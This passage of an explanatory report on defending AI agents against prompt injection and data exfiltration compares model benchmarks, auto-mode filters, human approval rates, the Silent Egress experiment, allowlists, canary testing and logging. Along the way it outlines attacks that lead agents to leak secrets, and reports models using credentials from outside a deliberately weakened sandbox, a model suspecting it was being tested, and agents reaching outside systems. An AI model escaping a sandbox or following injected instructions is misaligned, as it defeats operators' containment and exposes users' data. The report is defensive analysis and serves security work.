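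Each note therefore needs the labels that the context window had when the agent saved it. FIDES does something similar in its general model, by labelling any stored data that a tool may have written. A session should then load only notes that fit its zone. But an assistant that remembers everything will gradually collect restrictive labels, and the simulated agents in Gregory and colleagues' study never lost theirs. Keeping a separate memory for each zone limits this, but the assistant then can't remember in one zone what it learned in another. Asking the model to "clean" a note before saving it is not a substitute, because the attacker may still have influenced the cleaned text.

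Sub-agents cause the same problem within a single task. A main agent may hand web research to a helper that has no access to private data, then read the helper's report in a context window that contains customer records. The report is untrusted because the helper is a quarantined model returning free text, and Willison warned in 2023 that one model's output can pass an injection on to the next. It's easy to misclassify as trusted because it came from the company's own software. The main agent should receive fixed fields or a variable name, or the report should keep its untrusted label.

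The harness also has to cover unintended communication routes. If two sub-agents share a folder, one can write an unlabeled file that the other reads. Gregory and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Separate folders and network permissions for each zone prevent this more reliably than labels alone, because the sandbox enforces them even when the harness doesn't detect the communication.

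## Can better models, filters or human approval replace these restrictions?

Splitting an application, narrowing its data access and restricting its egress take work and make the application less useful. Builders could skip much of this if the model reliably ignored injected instructions, a filter caught the ones it followed, or a person checked every action. Models and filters improved so much during 2026 that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said Anthropic should have titled its August announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

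### How far models and filters have come

In a test by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. The tests differ, so these two rates aren't directly comparable. Within the newer benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

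Anthropic describes this benchmark in Opus 5's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a model. It has 28 scenarios, including coding and operating a computer through its screen, and 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, so a builder's choice of vendor matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, did about as well or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

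Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter on his post doubts that general prevention is impossible, because the paper behind that claim is about jailbreaks and a different kind of model might keep instructions and data separate.

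Filters add to the model's own defenses. Auto mode, a permission mode in Claude Code, replaces most approval prompts with two kinds of filter. Probes scan tool results for injected instructions and warn the model when they find them. A classifier then examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October Anthropic said it would also make it the default in most of its other apps.

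The best evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic's own browser test, which has 129 scenarios with attacks by professional testers and allows ten attempts at each:

| Model, with extended thinking | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
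| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 followed nearly a third of the attacks. That left hundreds for the filters to stop, and they missed one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic title, but it also reports OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Models have also become less likely to bypass restrictions on their own initiative. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more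 often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

### People approve almost everything

Human approval is the oldest of the three alternatives, and it has done worst. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and it reported 97% in its August post. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

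Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

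The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Another 110 got past both. A person who clicks through the same stream of prompts therefore adds very little to a filter.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer and may have been less careful. The study also measured obviously dangerous commands, not attacks designed to fool a classifier. Even so, the classifier blocked more than six times as many commands as the testers refused, and the setting alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

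People do scrutinise some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some rejections must be matters of taste, but the rate suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Anthropic has also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often when it goes off track. Interrupting depends on the user noticing the problem, which becomes harder as commands get longer and several agents run at once.

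Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can establish

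Anthropic bases its claim about prompt injection on tests it commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In each scenario, a successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran every scenario ten times per model, for 720 attempts on each. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with a comparable mode called Auto-review. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, so that comparison may already have been out of date.

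Zero successes are compatible with a true rate above zero. If the attempts were independent and each had a probability p of succeeding, all 720 would fail with probability (1 − p)⁷²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

The attempts weren't independent, though. The ten runs of a scenario repeat the same attack on the same task, so if one fails, the others probably will too. If they always gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 separate observations, and the limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4.1%. For cases in between, statisticians estimate an effective number of observations:

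effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With n = 720, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of attempts is about 131 and the limit is about 2.3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from results that are all zero. Testing three models doesn't help much, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios.

So the test supports a claim of "probably below 4%, and perhaps far below", but only for attacks like those it used. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacker could not adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode.

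The result is also weak evidence about the filters. With no additional safeguards, the same Claude models failed in only 0.09% of attempts on average, so auto mode had only about two successful attacks to stop in 2,160 attempts. The result is mostly due to the models, and the browser test is much better evidence for auto mode.

Anthropic also published a less favorable test, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, which suggests a real improvement. Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but an attacker would also look for those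 weaknesses.

Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted scope ambiguous. It found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because auto mode didn't check file edits.

### How small rates compound

An attacker who makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the repeated emails to the support assistant.

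Claude Opus 4.7 failed in about 0.1% of single attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. This formula predicts that 100 attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. Anthropic reports 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, which is lower than the prediction but still 50 to 60 times the rate for one attempt. Other models show the same pattern:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
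|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | about 10% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The measured rates are lower mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, and further attempts fail in the hard ones.

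Anthropic's coding test shows how uneven the risk can be. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. Those successes came from 13 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if all 40 had been equally difficult. With probes on, the success rate fell to 0.18%, and attacks succeeded in four scenarios. A company whose own task resembled one of the vulnerable scenarios would face a much higher risk than the average suggests.

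Small risks also add up across victims. If 10,000 agents read a planted page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect 20 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. A real attacker would also discard the pages that don't work and keep using one that does.

Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker, who gets many attempts and can optimise against the test scenarios. Outside attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated failures may get them noticed. This objection is fair for a carefully monitored company, but it matters less when the attacker can buy the same product and practise on his own copy.

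### Attackers who adapt

Low success rates on a fixed list of attacks have misled people before. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. They used methods that learn from failed attempts, including reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nicholas Carlini also contributed to Anthropic's August post, so Anthropic knows this argument.

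Those were mainly research defences around older models, and Opus 5 in auto mode won't necessarily fail the same way. Opus 5 has held up fairly well against Shade. In the computer-use test, where Shade optimised directly against the test cases, it succeeded in one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 and seven against Opus 4.8. In the coding test, however, Shade reused what it had learned from attacking earlier models, which made the test easier for Opus 5.

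Results can also vary sharply with the kind of work. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, the chance that an attack had succeeded rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the chance after 200 attempts was 57.1%. A builder therefore can't assume that a good coding result applies to a browser.

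The public can't make these comparisons for most models. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by spring 2026, and only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score from testing connectors against known attacks, and Google had published no injection benchmark for Gemini.

### Harmful requests that look legitimate

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether he could steal credentials by phishing a colleague. The email looked like an everyday request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

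The exercise tested one prompt, so 96% isn't a general success rate for phishing. The attack worked because Anthropic's defences in the model are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request himself. A model that follows its user's instructions more faithfully would not have helped. Anthropic says that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, and that only environmental controls would have stopped the attack, either an egress rule that blocks the request or a file rule that keeps the credentials out of reach.

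Anthropic has since added a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending secrets to an outside destination. This addresses the weakness directly, but a classifier still has to recognise the secret and the destination, and the August post doesn't report a rerun of the phishing prompt.

An attacker can also make a harmful step look like a normal part of the work. Willison (2026) imagines a third-party package whose instructions include running a helper program before the tests. The program steals data. Developers run helper programs constantly, and he can't see how any version of auto mode would stop this attack. A classifier that doesn't inspect the program has little evidence of harm, because the command is no different from thousands of legitimate ones.

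Later in August, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that made Claude Code run malicious code with Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant worked in three and four of five. These results show that the attack works, but five runs are too few to establish a rate, since three successes are consistent with anything from about 15% to 95%. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

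Willison (2026) added a correction to his account a few days later, after a reader pointed out that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never mistook text on a website for instructions. The attack is therefore consistent with the zero in 720, but it shows that an agent that resists injected instructions can still be vulnerable to other content an attacker supplies.

### Prompt defences and network defences in Silent Egress

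*Silent Egress*, the February 2026 study by researchers at eBay, is one of the few experiments that have compared prompt defences with network defences under the same attack. Lan and colleagues built an assistant around Qwen2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer. They put a secret key in its context window and asked it to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send the key to an attacker's server.

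They varied where on the page the instruction appeared (title, hidden description, body or link text), whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the key in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The widely quoted figure of 0.89 is the rate for pages reached through redirects. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user received contained no trace of the leak, so a filter that examined only the answer would have missed the leak.

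Splitting the key made the attack less reliable. The assistant contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the key in one request, but in only 185 of 240 when told to send it in pieces. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Lan and colleagues interpret this drop as stealth, since a filter that checks each request separately has less to detect.

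That interpretation is doubtful. Their measure counts any fragment of the key, so the low figure could also mean that the small model often sent something useless. They define a measure of how often all four pieces arrived but give no result for it. They also report that sensitive data appeared within the first three requests in only 15.8% of runs. By their definition, this can't be lower than the figure for the first request, so at least one of the two must be wrong. Splitting a secret plausibly still defeats simple filters, but these numbers don't measure how often.

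For the comparison of defences, they used the most direct attack, an instruction in the body of the page that asked for the key in one request, with 30 runs per defence:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that says never to follow web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
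| Both of these prompt defences | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The clearest result came from the allowlist, which stopped the key from leaking even though the model followed the attacker's instruction every time. The tags made no difference, and more than half the attacks succeeded even with both prompt defences.

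The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. Both filters ran outside the model and checked its requests after it had produced them, so they shouldn't have changed how often it tried. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings because of the monitoring, but they don't explain how it could have detected the monitoring. The filter for suspicious addresses also blocked any path containing the word "collect", which their attack used.

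Most of the percentages don't carry over to current commercial models. The experiment was set up to favour the attacker, with the secret in plain view and a minimal system prompt. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models might do worse, because they follow instructions more reliably and handle complicated ones better. The newer Claude results suggest otherwise, since those models follow their users' instructions closely but rarely follow injected text.

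Two findings are more likely to apply to other models. A filter that examines only the final answer can't detect data that leaves in a tool call, whichever model made the call. An allowlist treats a small model and a large one the same, because the model plays no part in its decision. Thirty runs were enough to check the allowlist because anyone can read its rule and predict the next result, but no number of runs gives the same assurance about a classifier. However, the attacker's domain wasn't on the list, so the experiment couldn't test leaks through a permitted destination, like the one in Claude Cowork.

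### Where both sides agree

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, that more of the evidence should come from people independent of Anthropic, and that some attacks look just like normal work. In 2025 he disputed an argument in The Economist that AI builders should imitate Victorian engineers, who built with wide safety margins because they couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron. Willison replied that security is different because an adversary will look for the 1% of attacks that get through.

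Anthropic agrees with much of this. It has written that protection in the model will never be 100% effective and "can't stand alone". The August post says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents says that a model's behaviour is not a security control and advises limiting network access to the destinations an agent needs.

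Both sides therefore want several layers. The benefit of a second layer depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first:

P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(second layer fails, given that the filter failed)

Anthropic argues that its probes and its classifier fail independently because one examines incoming text and the other outgoing actions. That is probably true of many attacks, but a plausible enough story could fool both. A network rule is more likely to fail independently because it only checks the destination against a list. For example, using invented numbers, if a filter missed 2% of attacks and 5% of those had a usable route through the allowlist, 0.1% of attacks would succeed.

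These restrictions also need better models, filters and human approval. An allowlist doesn't prevent a false answer or a deletion inside the project folder, and designs such as CaMeL and FIDES still need a person to judge the exceptions. Sandboxing also makes human approval more useful by reducing the number of approval prompts, which fell by 84% for Anthropic's users.

The main disagreement is about which protections users should get by default. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on most plans, but its operating-system sandbox is off by default. A typical session therefore depends mainly on the model and the classifier, with no egress rule behind them. Rehberger instead recommends running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or sandbox, with restricted egress, monitoring and no access to credentials. On current evidence, his advice is the better default for anyone whose files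 or credentials an attacker would want, because restricting egress or withholding credentials can stop the attacks that auto mode handles worst.

### What evidence would settle it

The most informative test would be an adaptive attack on auto mode itself, run by people Anthropic doesn't pay, with results reported for each scenario. The August test had 72 scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of scenarios are vulnerable, a tester would need about 3,000 independent ones with no successful attacks. Anthropic was still setting up a public bug bounty for Opus 5 when it published the system card. A bounty can't measure how often attacks succeed, but months without a valid report from motivated attackers would be stronger evidence than another test in which attacks tuned to an older model all fail.

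A direct comparison would help builders more. The same attackers would target three agents: one with auto mode and an open network, one with an allowlist and no classifier, and one with both. Testers would also count how many ordinary tasks each agent completed. The attacks should include the phishing prompt and a malicious package, since those are the cases in dispute. If auto mode alone did as well as the combination, the case for making every user configure egress rules would be much weaker.

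Experience in the field will be harder to interpret. Willison predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but a year without a publicised disaster would prove little because successful thefts can go unnoticed. Anthropic notes that once an injection has made an agent send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

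## How does an operator choose a configuration and check that it holds?

An operator can choose a configuration by listing the inputs outsiders can write to, the private data the agent can read, and the routes through which data can leave. They then cut or supervise every path that joins all three. The lists have to describe the running system, because a design document may include a restriction that nobody turned on.

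### Finding the paths in the support assistant

Suppose the company first builds its support assistant with one credential for the whole customer database, a tool that fetches any web page, and an email account that can send to anyone.

The first list sorts inputs by who can write them. Outsiders can write the incoming email, the free text in an account, and web pages, including the company's own product pages if they show customer reviews.

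The second list covers the data the application can read. Here it has two entries, the account of the customer who wrote in and everyone else's accounts. The operator should list everything the credential permits the application to read, even if the tools normally request much less.

The third list covers the four outbound routes: the text of the reply, the web request, the DNS lookup before that request, and any image or link in the reply.

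Because everything meets in one context window, any of these inputs can affect what the assistant does with any of the data. The number of paths is therefore:

3 inputs × 2 kinds of data × 4 routes = 24

The operator doesn't have to deal with the 24 paths one by one, because removing an entry from a list removes every path through it:

| Restriction | Paths left |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| The credential covers only the current customer's account | 3 × 1 × 4 = 12 |
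| The assistant fetches only the company's product pages, and the proxy checks each name before looking it up | 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 |
| The harness removes images and outside links from replies | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 |

The three remaining paths all end in the text of the reply. The harness sends the reply only to the address on the account, so the customer's record goes back to that customer. The company should also check who can read its web server's logs. If an outside agency runs the site, it can see every URL the assistant requests.

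The count is only a checklist, because it doesn't measure how likely or harmful each path is. One path to the whole database is worse than several paths to a single order.

### Measuring the result

OpenAI's guide compares configurations by their reachable surface, effective blast radius and maximum completed effect. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

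| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable data | 650,000 customer records | The current account and the late order |
| Reachable destinations | Any website, name server or email address | The company's product pages and the address on the account |
| Effective blast radius | Theft of any customer's records, and phishing from the company's address | A false or unwanted reply to one customer, with at most that customer's own two records |
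| Maximum completed effect | Sending customer records to an attacker | Sending that reply |

The last two rows look similar because nobody supervises either version. They would differ more if the company added a refund tool that needs an employee's approval. The reachable surface would then include payments. The maximum completed effect would barely change, because the assistant could prepare a refund but not issue one. The blast radius would grow, because the employee might approve a fraudulent refund. An operator who looked only at the maximum completed effect would underestimate the risk of adding the tool.

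One drawback of the narrower configuration is that the assistant can no longer open a courier's tracking page, which a customer with a late parcel would want it to do.

### A task that needs all three properties

Suppose a customer's new phone arrives broken, and she asks the company to email proof of purchase to her insurer, whose address appears only in her email. To send it, the assistant has to read untrusted text, open a private record and write to an outsider.

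The company should first ask whether this task needs an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks. Here the customer could log in, download the document and forward it herself in a minute, so the assistant would never have to write to a stranger.

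If the company still wants the assistant to send it, it can use four controls:

| Control | How it works here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower data | Ordinary code fills a template with the order number, item, date and price | Those four fields can still reach the wrong person |
| Fixed recipients | The model picks an insurer from a list, and the harness supplies the address | The model can pick the wrong insurer, or quote an attacker's claim number at the right one |
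| Approval of the exact content | An employee sees the final message, recipient and attachments, and the harness sends only that version | The employee may approve without reading, or may not know that the address is false |
| Delayed sending | The harness waits an hour and tells the customer how to cancel | The message goes out if she doesn't see the notice in time |

Narrowing the data should come first because it still limits the harm if the other three fail. The template also stops the model from hiding other information in the wording.

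Approval works only if it applies to one specific message. McKerchar recommends tying each approval to its request cryptographically, so that the agent can't simulate or replay the approval, and suggests a unique code in a chat message as a simpler start. OpenAI says the reviewer should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because a familiar service name isn't enough to judge a request. Approval can take seconds to minutes, and somebody has to be available to give it.

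A delay is the weakest of the four because the harness still sends the message if nobody objects. It becomes much stronger if the harness waits for the customer to confirm from her registered address, since she knows whether she made the request. Even without confirmation, a delay can help staff notice an attack on many customers, because the messages collect in a queue before any are sent.

These controls work best together. Suppose the company gets 200 such requests a day and 180 of them name an insurer on its list. The assistant can send the messages for those 180 from the template, and employees check the other 20. Having fewer messages to check matters because people approve more carelessly as prompts accumulate. If a mistaken message would do serious harm even with these controls, an employee should do the task instead.

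### Testing the boundaries

The operator should test the assistant in staging, a separate copy of the application with invented customers, mainly by planting canary data. Canary data has no legitimate use, so any copy found outside is evidence of a leak. The tester puts a different canary in the current account, in another customer's account and in the harness's credential store, and can tell which restriction failed from which canary escapes. The model may translate or encode a canary, so the tester should also check whether any request reached the outside server, regardless of the request's content.

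The tester next places hostile instructions in an email, an attachment, an account note and a product review, each asking for an outcome that the design forbids. If the model ignores them, the test shows how the model behaves but not whether the allowlist works, so the tester should also send the same forbidden tool calls directly through the harness, as if the model had produced them.

The third kind of test attempts forbidden connections from inside the environment where the assistant runs:

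| Attempt | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Fetch a listed product page | The page arrives |
| Fetch a page from the tester's own outside server | The server receives nothing |
| Look up a unique name in the tester's own domain | The domain's name server receives nothing |
| Read account 9032 during a task for account 4711 | The token service refuses, and the database returns no rows |
| Send a reply to an unlisted address | Nothing arrives |
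| Include an outside image in a reply | The delivered message contains no image |

The first attempt is needed because a broken network connection would make all the web tests appear to pass. Where possible, the tester should also check whether anything arrived at the receiving end, since an error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that no data got out.

AI developers' own test environments turned out to be less isolated in 2026 than the developers believed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the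 activity, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a boundary holds. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, advises assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until its containment proves otherwise.

### Repeating the tests after a change

A configuration that passes its tests can become unsafe when someone adds a tool or an allowlist entry. Suppose the company permits the courier's website so that the assistant can check parcels. If the site also accepts delivery instructions, an injected email might now cause the assistant to redirect a parcel. The operator has to test both the new page the assistant can read and the new action it can take.

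OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as separately, and blocking newly exposed actions until their owner has reviewed them. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Most pairs will be harmless, so the operator can start by testing those that combine access to private data with an outbound route. Updates to existing connectors and new execution environments need the same review.

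The tests should also cover access that the company has revoked. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical support agent that triages tickets and retrieves account information. Its operator adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions that it saved at start-up. Because the agents aren't well separated, the attacker then reaches others that handle billing and refunds. A tester can check for outdated permission decisions by revoking a permission while the assistant is running and immediately trying to use it.

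McKerchar suggests letting the agent propose a new tool or destination as an ordinary code change. The proposal goes through automatic checks and takes effect only after a person approves it. The review can take hours, but it stops an injected instruction from permanently widening the agent's access.

An application's access can grow even when no one changes its configuration. NVIDIA's Red Team warns that a long-running sandbox collects credentials, code and files from earlier tasks, so its contents may no longer match the operator's list of data the application can read. The team recommends deleting the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine, and regularly checking that the isolation still works.

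### What the logs must record

An investigator has to be able to distinguish an attempt that a control blocked from a leak that succeeded. The harness's record of tool calls can't do this alone, because it looks the same in both cases:

| Record | Blocked attempt | Completed leak |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | Fetch a page at collector.example | Fetch a page at collector.example |
| Data in the context window | Account 4711 and order 7 | Account 4711 and order 7 |
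| Proxy's decision | Refused | Allowed |
| Result | No lookup, no connection, no data sent | Connected, 1,300 bytes sent, server returned an error |

In the last row, the data leaked even though the server returned an error, because the server had already received the data in the request. A log that records only whether the tool call succeeded would classify this leak as a failed call.

OpenAI's minimum log records who started the task, which agent ran it, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result. These entries come from different systems, so each needs a shared task number for an investigator to match them. For a permitted service with many customers, such as cloud storage, the log should also identify the receiving account, because an upload to an attacker's account otherwise looks like normal work.

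The log needs protection too. The joint guidance advises isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. In its example, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because it has broad write access. OpenAI recommends recording references and decisions instead of full content where possible, since a complete copy of every context window would itself be a valuable collection of customer data.

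An operator adding egress controls to an existing assistant can start by only logging traffic to learn what is normal. McKerchar suggests adding alerts for large uploads and for connections to newly registered domains. He also proposes recording which destination each secret normally goes to and treating its first observed use as legitimate. Trusting the first use saves work, but if that use is an attack, the system will treat the attacker's destination as legitimate. For a few valuable credentials, it's safer to enter the destinations by hand.

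OpenAI recommends response drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Operators can use canary data in that drill to measure how long staff take to notice the attempt, stop the agent, revoke its access and determine whether any data got out.

### What official bodies require and advise

Most official guidance on agents is advisory, and the binding rules that apply to a company are usually more general. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk when a company handles personal data, but it doesn't prescribe trust zones or an egress allowlist.

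The joint guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026) is the most detailed government advice on these questions. The US National Security Agency, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres co-wrote it. On zoning, it recommends putting high-risk agents in separate domains and controlling every handoff between agents. On access, it recommends the minimum privileges for each task and temporary credentials for high-impact actions. On egress, it lists network traffic as an example of an action that may need human approval because an error would have serious consequences.

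Taken literally, the advice on egress would require an employee to approve almost every page the support assistant opens. People pay less attention to prompts they see often, so this would probably be less safe than carefully reviewing each new destination before adding it to the allowlist, and requiring approval for individual messages only when the recipient is unlisted.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that opens customer accounts arguably goes beyond this limit, even after the operator has narrowed its access. A cautious operator would begin with questions that the assistant can answer from a public manual, and add account access once the boundary tests pass. The agencies recommend this kind of phased deployment, but they don't say that a successful first phase makes sensitive work acceptable.

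The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers less on agents so far. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use for their own systems and that companies can adopt voluntarily. NIST is preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular uses, and plans one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, contains only an annotated outline covering predictive AI. The project took its current name that day because an executive order of 29 September requires federal departments to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

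The same change affected NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards, so companies don't have to follow its advice. Before the change, the center asked the public about agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. Respondents also wanted implementation guidance from the government, which the agent overlays are meant to supply.

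OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes non-binding security guidance, maintains a 2025 list of risks for language-model applications and a separate 2026 list for agents. The government agencies recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling but warn that the 2025 list concentrates on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. An operator can use the lists to check whether the hostile documents and connection tests leave out a known kind of attack. The operator still has to trace the paths in the running system, because neither list can show which paths exist in a particular application.
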